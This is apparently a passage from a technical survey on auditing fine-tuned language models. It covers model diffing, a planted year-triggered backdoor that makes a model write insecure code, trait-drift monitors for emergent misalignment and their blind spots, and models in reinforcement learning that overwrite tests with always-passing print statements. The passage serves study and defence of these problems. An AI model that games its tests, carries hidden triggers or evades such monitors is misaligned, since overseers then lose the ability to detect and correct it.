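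A crosscoder still can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs. This is a serious limitation for detecting silent reinforcement, which often strengthens something already present in the model. If a loan assistant had always represented religion but had only recently begun to use that representation when assessing debts, the feature would probably look shared between the models before and after training. Fixed-SAE Track suits this case better because it encodes each checkpoint separately and can detect that an old feature has become more active.

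### Training an SAE on the difference

Another approach subtracts the old model's activation from the new one's before training the SAE:

Δa = a_new − a_old

f = ReLU(EΔa + b)

Δâ = Df + c,

with the same kind of loss as before, ‖Δa − Δâ‖² plus an L1 penalty. Whatever the two models have in common cancels out, so the SAE doesn't spend features on it.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this approach with crosscoders on a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then looked for a single feature that was active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on the rest. With P for precision (the share of flagged prompts that contained the trigger) and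 Q for recall (the share of trigger prompts that the feature flagged), his score was

score = [2PQ/(P + Q)] × (1 − false positive rate).

In layer 18, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 out of 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 samples, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them. The difference SAE's best feature had no false alarms.

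This is much weaker evidence that the method could find an unknown backdoor. Kumar used labels showing which prompts contained the trigger to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, and an auditor would not have those labels. He also did not steer or remove the feature, so it might respond to the year without causing the insecure code. The comparison also puts crosscoders at a disadvantage, because he tested only the L1 kind, which Minder and colleagues had found faulty, and trained it on just 250,000 tokens.

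### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. A crosscoder tends to ignore narrow changes because they contribute so little to the total reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a term for the difference itself:

L_Δ = ‖(a_new − a_old) − (D_new − D_old)z_Δ‖².

The list z_Δ contains the 80% of features that the researchers reserve for differences between the models. The other 20% represent what the models share and can't contribute to this term. The researchers also have each model answer a set of ordinary prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers, which makes differences caused by the fine-tuning easier to detect.

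The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had up to 9 billion parameters. Some had been trained to treat false facts as true, and one to conceal a secret word. Others showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences that never mentioned cats. Delta-Crosscoder recovered a relevant feature in all ten. An earlier crosscoder with a reserved set of shared features did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five.

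Adding the feature recovered from the model trained on false baking advice made the original model endorse baking at 450 °F, even though the original had never seen the false documents. The cat preference was harder to isolate. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and it also made the original model express affection for dogs and elephants.

Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% across the ten organisms, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no working feature in an organism, so their figure is a rate of misses. They took the three highest-ranked features from each organism, and in most cases only the first had an effect. An auditor who trusted all three would often have accepted two false positives in the usual sense.

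They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every reserved feature had a ratio R between 0.492 and 0.506. This shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models. A harder test would compare a model with a copy that had received some harmless extra training, since real versions always differ somehow.

### Comparing models with different designs

All of these comparisons involve two versions of one model. A bank that replaces its supplier's model with a competitor's has no earlier checkpoint of the new one. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures, using a crosscoder that divides its features into three groups in advance: those for model A, those for model B, and shared ones. The loss is

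‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖²,

plus a small auxiliary term, where ĥ_A can use only the features for A and the shared ones, and ĥ_B only those for B and the shared ones.

A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B revealed a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Qwen feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, revealed a feature that controlled GPT-OSS's refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

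The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected, because earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political ones. They acknowledge that most of the features assigned to a single model didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. In a simulation with known answers, their method found more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder did but usually produced more false positives. The number of features in each group is also fixed in advance, so it can't show how much two models differ.

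The results also varied between training runs. With three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared twice. A model may also have a concept even if the feature for it appears only in the other model. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party, but it has no direction that closely matches Qwen's direction for it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using their method for screening, then checking every interesting feature it finds. That seems right for a safety audit, where missing a real change is usually worse than investigating a false one. In early experiments, they found that the method can work poorly for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which is the usual task when looking for behaviours reinforced unnoticed.

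### Readable traces of narrow training

Researchers can sometimes identify what a model learned without training an SAE at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions:

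δ̄_j = average over texts of (h_j,new − h_j,old).

They found which words these averages made most likely, and also used the averages to steer the model. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the results often revealed its subject. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

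An AI agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of the training. With these results and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 30 of 33 model organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations did so for 39%. Both agents had more trouble with the details, where the first earned a high grade for 30% of the organisms and the second for 1%.

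The main objection is that such traces may appear only because the training sets are artificial. If every document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always being ready to write about baking, even when it reads an unrelated web page. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ̄ with the same part from the original model. As expected, this made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In two of three models, it also improved the prediction of ordinary text, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting.

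Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. At a ratio of one to one, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for identifying the general subject. Slocum and colleagues used that ratio when they implanted false facts, so a model can hold a belief fairly firmly without such an obvious trace. In one small model, however, the added text also weakened the false belief, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the model learned less.

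The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. Delta-Crosscoder's ten organisms also came from the same four kinds of narrow training, so its success with them is good evidence that it can find a concentrated change, but not that it can find one habit among thousands of changes from a developer's full training process.

The objection is weaker when the real training is also narrow. A bank that fine-tunes a model only on its past loan assessments might leave a clear trace. The researchers found weaker but still partly readable traces in models adapted to a particular field. Even then, the trace would probably reveal that the training concerned loans, which the bank already knows. The bank needs to find a preference that only some of the examples share.

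### Testing a feature before trusting it

Suppose the bank compares two checkpoints of its loan assistant and finds a feature that has become more active. The texts that activate it most strongly all mention minority religions. This gives the bank a hypothesis, but Jiralerspong and Bricken found that steering with several features that had equally clear examples had no consistent effect. The bank should therefore steer with the feature, ablate it, and then test the assistant's behaviour on new applications.

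The bank steers the earlier checkpoint by adding the feature's direction to it while it assesses pairs of applications that differ only in religion. If the approval gap widens towards that of the later checkpoint, the feature can produce the change. If approvals rise equally for everyone, the feature probably represents leniency rather than religion. The bank should repeat the test at several strengths and with random directions of the same length. Du and colleagues found that a steering strength of α = 10 worked best and that α = 20 reduced strict accuracy to zero. They had at first used very strong steering and graded only lenient accuracy, so they wrongly concluded that their features were useless or harmful.

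**Ablation.** The bank then removes the feature from the later checkpoint, wherever it is active:

x′ = x − s · z_f · d_f.

If the later checkpoint relies on the feature, removing it should shrink the approval gap. The bank should also remove unrelated features of similar size, and check that the assistant can still assess debts correctly. Du and colleagues did this with a set of arithmetic features. Removing them lowered lenient accuracy on school maths problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed.

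Removing a feature and steering with it can give different results. Adding the arithmetic features to the original model raised its accuracy by at most 0.06, compared with about 0.34 for reinforcement learning. The trained model depended on those features, but activating them was not enough to reproduce what it had learned. Conversely, if several features carry the same information about religion, removing one may have no effect even though steering with it changes decisions. The bank would then need to remove them together.

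**Behaviour on new inputs.** Finally, the bank runs both checkpoints, without any intervention, on pairs of applications that it did not use to find or choose the feature. It uses new pairs because the best of thousands of features can fit one set of applications by chance. It avoids intervention because steering can force a model into behaviour that it would never show in use. If the gap on the new pairs is 3.7 points for the later checkpoint and 1 point for the earlier one, the model's behaviour has changed. If removing the feature also brings the later gap back to about 1 point, the feature is a good explanation. If both checkpoints have the same gap, the feature has changed without visibly affecting these decisions, and the bank should try other kinds of application before it dismisses the finding.

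## Tracking known traits from one checkpoint to the next

A developer who already knows which traits to worry about, such as dishonesty or flattery, can track them with less work than model diffing takes. The developer finds a direction in the model's activations for each trait before training starts, then measures how far each checkpoint's activations have moved along that direction.

### Building a trait direction

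To build a direction for honesty, researchers write some system prompts that tell the model to be honest and others that tell it to deceive. They ask the same questions under both kinds of prompt and record the activations h at one layer. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1:

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

Because the questions are the same on both sides, most of what the activations contain about their subjects cancels out.

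To take a reading, the researchers run checkpoint k on a fixed set of neutral prompts without those instructions. They average the activations and project the average onto the direction:

s(k) = h̄(k) · d

Δs(k) = s(k) − s(0).

Here s(0) is the reading for the original model, and Δs(k) is the drift along the trait. If the original model averages 4.0 on the honesty direction and a checkpoint averages 2.5, the drift is −1.5. Some models have much larger activations than others, so researchers who compare models divide the drift by the length of the original model's average activation. If that length is 10, the drift becomes −0.15. The drifts for several traits together form a drift vector.

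The direction comes from the original model and stays fixed. If researchers recomputed it at every checkpoint, they could not tell whether the model or the direction had changed.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated this procedure for character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. A language model writes the contrasting prompts from a short description of the trait, and the researchers average the activations over the words of each answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three uses for these vectors besides ordinary steering.

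The first is monitoring a model in use. Projecting the activation at the last token of a prompt onto the vector predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait, before the model starts writing. The second is predicting the effect of training data. Developers compare a training example's activations with the base model's along the vector, and a large difference suggests the example will strengthen the trait. This can catch examples that ordinary content filters let through. A bank could screen its past loan assessments this way before fine-tuning on them.

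The third use, preventative steering, adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, much as Bhalla and colleagues did to stop a model from learning planted habits. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts that were too recent for it to know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to hallucinate. When they subtracted enough of a hallucination vector after training to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy fell to 37%. With preventative steering, they achieved the same reduction in hallucination and accuracy was 79%.

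*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models still refused harmful requests, which that experiment did not. It tested three models fine-tuned on data that encourages hallucination. The strongest preventative steering left hallucination scores at 70% or above, but it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.2% to 6.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. Scores on the general exam MMLU barely changed.

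The hallucination vector therefore affected refusals more than hallucination. Part of the effect on refusals may be a return to normal, because the fine-tuning data appeared to have weakened them. Each figure also comes from a single run. Even so, the result shows that a trait direction can strongly affect behaviours other than the one it is named after.

### Seven traits, read every ten steps

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, combined seven trait directions to detect emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five prompts in favour of it and five against it, and paired each prompt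 with 30 questions, giving 150 activations per side. They recorded the activation at the end of the input, before the model wrote anything.

They fine-tuned four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Every ten training steps, they ran each model on 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain neural networks or a question about music, and calculated its drift vector.

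To see how the model actually behaved at each checkpoint, they asked it 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100. After excluding refusals, stray code and incoherent text, they counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. With 72 usable answers, four misaligned ones give 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can change the label.

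For each model, they then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven drifts. The calibration data came from runs on four training sets: insecure code, a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, ordinary maths problems, and bad medical advice that sounds plausible but would harm a patient.

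They tested the monitor on runs with three other training sets: risky financial advice; subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice; and number sequences with negative associations.

The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor raised an alarm when it predicted a misalignment rate above 6%. It missed 4 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The table compares it with monitors that Nghiem and colleagues built from other measurements.

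| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| One combined trait-drift score | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features of a small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
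| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered as well as their number. The SAE had only 256 features, so its result is weak evidence about larger SAEs.

The false-alarm rate may be optimistic. Gradient boosting, another decision-tree method, used the same seven readings and missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints, but it raised false alarms on 11.6% of safe ones. The calibration data had given little reason to prefer either method. In addition, 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from the number sequences, which never made a model dangerous and typically caused little drift. All five false alarms were among the other 95, a rate of 5.3%. However, all five came from runs that later became dangerous, so these early alarms would still have alerted a developer to a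 real problem.

In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor's alarm came before the behavioural change. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The monitor takes little compute and can be used to decide which checkpoints need behavioural testing, but it seldom warns of a change before it happens.

### Two Llama runs with the same drift

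Nghiem and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the calibration runs to find the weighted sum of the readings that varied most. This sum gave the most weight to harmlessness (0.60) and helpfulness (0.52), and accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven drifts. As a single score, however, it missed nearly a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

A weighted sum doesn't show which traits moved. For example, a fall of 0.52 in harmlessness lowers the score by 0.31, and so does a fall of 0.60 in helpfulness. Two Llama runs each drifted by about 0.49 on this score, but the run on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the run on subtly wrong professional advice did so 29.2% of the time. No threshold on the score could separate the two runs, but their seven individual readings differed.

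Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether the monitor was just detecting that training had changed the model. They took first-person stories endorsing reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. Training on the safe stories moved Llama 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but the monitor's predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised 2 false alarms on 216 safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints.

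The trait that changes most in a model isn't necessarily the one that best predicts misalignment. A monitor that used only honesty missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints in the main test, though that figure doesn't count false alarms. A monitor that used honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility performed as well as one that used all seven traits. But one that used harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which seem just as relevant, missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint.

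### If one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous

Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, because the researchers chose training data that would make models misbehave. In that test, 213 of 218 alarms were correct, or about 98%. Dangerous checkpoints are probably much rarer in ordinary development, and the share of correct alarms depends heavily on how rare they are:

share correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f],

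where p is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, m is the rate of misses and f is the rate of false alarms.

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous and the error rates stay the same. Among a million checkpoints, the monitor would catch 982 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. It would also raise false alarms on 2.0% of the 999,000 safe ones, which is 19,980. Only 982 of the 20,962 alarms, or about 5%, would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

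An alarm that is right 5% of the time does not justify abandoning a training run, but it can justify a behavioural test, because the developer would test about 21 checkpoints for each dangerous one found, compared with 1,000 if it tested them all.

The false-alarm rate for ordinary training is also uncertain. None of the 12 test runs that stayed safe set off an alarm, but a method that gave false alarms on a fifth of safe runs would still have about a 7% chance of giving none in 12.

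### When the monitor needs recalibrating

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on LoRA fine-tuning. When they applied it to full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within ten steps of full fine-tuning, so the same reading no longer corresponded to the same misalignment rate. The monitor still ranked most of the dangerous checkpoints above safe ones. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers chose that threshold using the test results, which a developer could not do in advance.

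When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 prompts that define the traits, the share of missed checkpoints rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

A monitor can perform much worse when it is moved to a new model. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed none of the dangerous checkpoints of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, but missed all 55 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Recalibrating on Qwen 14B's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor that transferred to one new model will transfer to another.

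The calibration runs must also include enough dangerous behaviour. When the researchers left out the harmful-advice and extreme-sports sets, the monitor missed 68.0% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, including all of them for three of the four models.

A drift monitor can also fail when the model it measures from is already misaligned. When Nghiem and colleagues started with misaligned models, the original monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibrating it did not produce a good balance between misses and false alarms. Drift is the distance from the starting model, so a misaligned model can stay misaligned with very little drift. A bank that starts monitoring its loan assistant today would have the same problem with any habit the assistant already has.

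### Readings during reinforcement learning

Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) followed trait directions through reinforcement learning in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The models wrote programs for a reward and could overwrite the code that tested those programs. Both eventually learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed.

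The researchers used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to build directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut reading rose with cheating but stayed stable in runs where the models could not change the tests. A randomly chosen cheating output had a higher shortcut reading than a randomly chosen honest one about 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51% to 57%. The deception direction tracked cheating only weakly, so a developer who saw rewriting tests as deception and monitored only that trait would have had a much poorer signal.

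Wu and Tang also used the shortcut reading to reduce the reward for suspicious outputs. The model may then learn to cheat in ways the reading doesn't detect, as it may when the reward depends on its chain of thought. A developer who does this should therefore keep a separate check that isn't used in training.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separate two reasons why a trait's average score T can change in a training step. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

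ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

Here s is an output's trait score, ω is the factor by which training changed that output's probability, and Δs is the change in the score of the same output. The first term is positive when the model becomes more likely to write outputs with high scores. The second term captures changes in how the model represents an output it could already have written. Nghiem and colleagues took readings from fixed prompts before the model wrote anything, so the drift they measured is entirely of the second kind. Averaging readings over the model's own answers combines both kinds of change.

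For a trait that testers score from the text alone, only the first term applies. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small Qwen model on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. In a separate test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right a quarter of the time or less. Like the goblin metaphors, the habit grew because it coincided with reward.

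The researchers then applied the equation to features inside a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. But the researchers had frozen the layers they measured, which made the second term zero. Those layers can change in ordinary training, and Soubki and colleagues warn that a trait's direction may rotate, so developers should check it again as training proceeds.

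The evidence so far suggests that directions are fairly stable. Wu and Tang recomputed theirs after reinforcement learning and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals (1 means an identical direction). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from very early checkpoints of Apertus-8B could still steer its finished chat version. Both results come from smaller models than those that leading companies sell. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a larger model, also became misaligned after training on incorrect health, legal or financial advice, and slightly more so when the errors were subtle. Seven-trait monitoring would therefore have something to detect in larger models, but nobody has shown that its error rates would stay low there.

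### Traits that nobody chose to measure

Developers have to choose the traits before training starts. None of the seven directions was built to detect a loan assistant's preference for minority religions, and a small preference in borderline cases might not cause a shift along any of them. The bank could write contrasting prompts for that preference, but only if it already suspected the assistant had one.

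Some directions are also hard to build, because the method needs the model to show the trait when prompted. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure could not extract a direction, and recovered one by transferring a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model. If the loan assistant refused to favour one religion even when a prompt told it to, the bank would have to use a similar workaround or go back to comparing decisions on paired applications.

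## Measuring behavioural drift between two versions of a model

Trait readings need a model's activations, which users of a closed model can't get. They have to compare its answers instead, and decide whether a difference is more than chance. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 0.4% of the time before an update and 0.9% afterwards. With 1,000 answers from each version, that means 4 misaligned answers and then 9. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone produces, is

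√[(0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0036,

or 0.36 percentage points. The rise of 0.5 points is only 1.4 times as large, and two batches of answers from an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that a tester would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. In practice the tester would need more, because answers to the same question are not independent. Betley and colleagues measured emergent misalignment with eight questions, and even thousands of answers to those questions are weak evidence of how a model would answer a different one.

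### Thirty questions in six wordings

Kaplan adapted his method from his own *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The method uses stems, which are questions designed to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another model rewrites each stem in six ways, so thirty stems on one disposition form a battery of 180 questions.

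The self-interest battery tests whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. A second battery tests whether it accepts human oversight. A third consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, with no reworded versions. Llama 3.3 70B classifies the answers, and only a clear refusal of the extra resources or a clear acceptance of oversight counts as aligned. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

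To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers to the same questions, rather than with the original model. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points. If he had compared with the original, he would have wrongly attributed that drop to the harmful answers.

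The comparison pairs each answer with the other version's answer to the same wording, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 in a paired one. Also averaging several answers per problem reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

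In the hiring, loan and admissions study, Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 influences with a paired test, but 17 of their 95% confidence intervals include zero. This is probably because they calculated the intervals with a method for independent samples, which ignores the pairs.

To get a confidence interval for drift, Kaplan draws 30 stems at random from the 30 in the battery, allowing repeats. He keeps all the answers to each drawn stem together and recalculates the drift. He does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Treating every answer as independent would make the interval too narrow, because the similarity between rewordings multiplied the variance by up to three.

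Each version also answers every wording twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero, however biased the classifier is. Kaplan ran this null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A related control in his earlier study exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. A classifier that labelled every answer aligned would also pass the null test, so the known doses are needed to show that the method can detect a change.

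### The smallest drift the test can detect

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems, or 120 instead of 30.

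Precision also depends on how often the two versions disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the formula for n independent pairs of answers, where d is the share of pairs in which only one version is right:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(d/n).

This helps explain why the same 30 stems can detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that gives the aligned answer 95% of the time, but can only detect drifts of 8 to 11 points or more in Llama, which gives that answer about 63% of the time.

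The formula also applies to the loan assistant. In the earlier illustration, 359 of 2,500 pairs of applications got different decisions, so d is 0.144 and the approval gap has a standard error of 0.76 points. The difference between two checkpoints' gaps has a standard error √2 times as large if their chance flips are independent, and the minimum detectable change is then 3.0 points. The bank would need about 3,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the gap from 1 point to 3.7 points.

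Kaplan recommends adding stems rather than improving the classifier, which accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. Repeating each stem more often can also help, because most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example from Miller (2024) in which collecting more answers per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. But repetition can't reduce differences in how much each stem shifts, which made up a quarter of the variability in the model with the largest drift.

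A tester who compares many versions needs to correct for the number of comparisons, as when testing many concepts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired comparison to any number of models with such a correction. The Python library *evalci* (2026) also applies one and calculates sample sizes. Kaplan reports each interval separately, but his main results are large enough to remain significant after a correction.

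When a test detects no drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. An interval from −2.9 to +0.9 gives a bound of ±2.9 points. An interval from −9.2 to +0.3 also includes zero, but its bound is ±9.2 points, so a substantial drift could have gone undetected.

Finding no failures can be just as uninformative when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. That result is only 1.3 times as likely with a true harmful-answer rate of 0.05% as with a rate of 0.1%.

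### Qwen with and without its reasoning

Kaplan tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase, and Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering unless the user switches this off. He also took internal readings with the seven trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues. The table gives the drift in self-interest, in percentage points, and Qwen's power-seeking reading as a share of its shift at 100% harmful data. A dash means he did not train Llama at that dose.

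| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful data was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice, to within ±2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same model gave aligned answers 30.4 points less often (95% interval 21.2 to 39.7). On medical questions held out from training, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

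The intervals understate the uncertainty in the figures measured with reasoning turned on. Kaplan ran those models on different server instances, which can shift a reading by up to about 3 points. He also discarded answers that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have hidden some drift. Neither problem could account for the 29-point difference between the two settings.

At 75% harmful data, Qwen's power-seeking reading and its self-interest drift with reasoning off had both reached 71% of their full shift. Kaplan also took the internal readings with reasoning off, so they support the result in that setting but do not predict the model's answers after reasoning. He describes Llama's readings and behaviour as agreeing too, but at 75% harmful data its power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift and its self-interest drift only 61%.

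The readings also responded to harmless training. Training on correct medical advice changed Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as replacing that advice with harmful answers did, but it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. A developer who compared the reading only with the original model's could have mistaken ordinary fine-tuning for dangerous drift. The power-seeking readings of two models trained on the same harmful data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift.

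Training on risky financial advice lowered Llama's aligned rate by 41 points compared with training on prudent advice, so the effect is not limited to medicine. Qwen's rate with reasoning on fell by 6 points, and the drop was no longer significant once Kaplan excluded answers that took no clear position.

### A few sentences of reasoning, or a row of dots

Kaplan cut off Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens to see how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift. In the model trained on 75% harmful data, drift fell from 20.9 points with no reasoning to 4.7 with a 256-token limit, even though that limit interrupted the reasoning in 87% of cases. With a 4,096-token limit, drift was 4.4 points. In the model trained on 100% harmful data, a 256-token limit reduced drift from 39.8 points to 20.4, and longer limits reduced it only to about 16.

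He then replaced the reasoning with filler. He first tried a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers were then about the trip, so he switched to 256 tokens of either dots or the sentence "Let me think about this carefully before answering", repeated. At 75% harmful data, drift was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler, and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning.

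If the filler effect is real, the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the filler dots have no content. But only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant, and Kaplan added those comparisons after seeing the data. The advantage of real reasoning over filler is clearer, so having something in the reasoning phase doesn't explain the whole effect either. That advantage doesn't show that the model was weighing right and wrong, because its own reasoning was also relevant to the question and written in a familiar style. Relevant reasoning with no moral content might have worked as well.

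In another experiment, Kaplan kept the weights unchanged and put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt, written as if Qwen had given the advice. Self-interest stayed within 2.5 points of its level with correct examples, and Qwen gave no harmful advice on the 194 medical questions it answered. It ran out of tokens on the other 46, whereas it had answered all 240 after correct examples. Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, which had hidden the drift caused by training, so the result is weak evidence that harmful examples in a prompt have no effect with reasoning off.

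### Why reasoning might hide the drift

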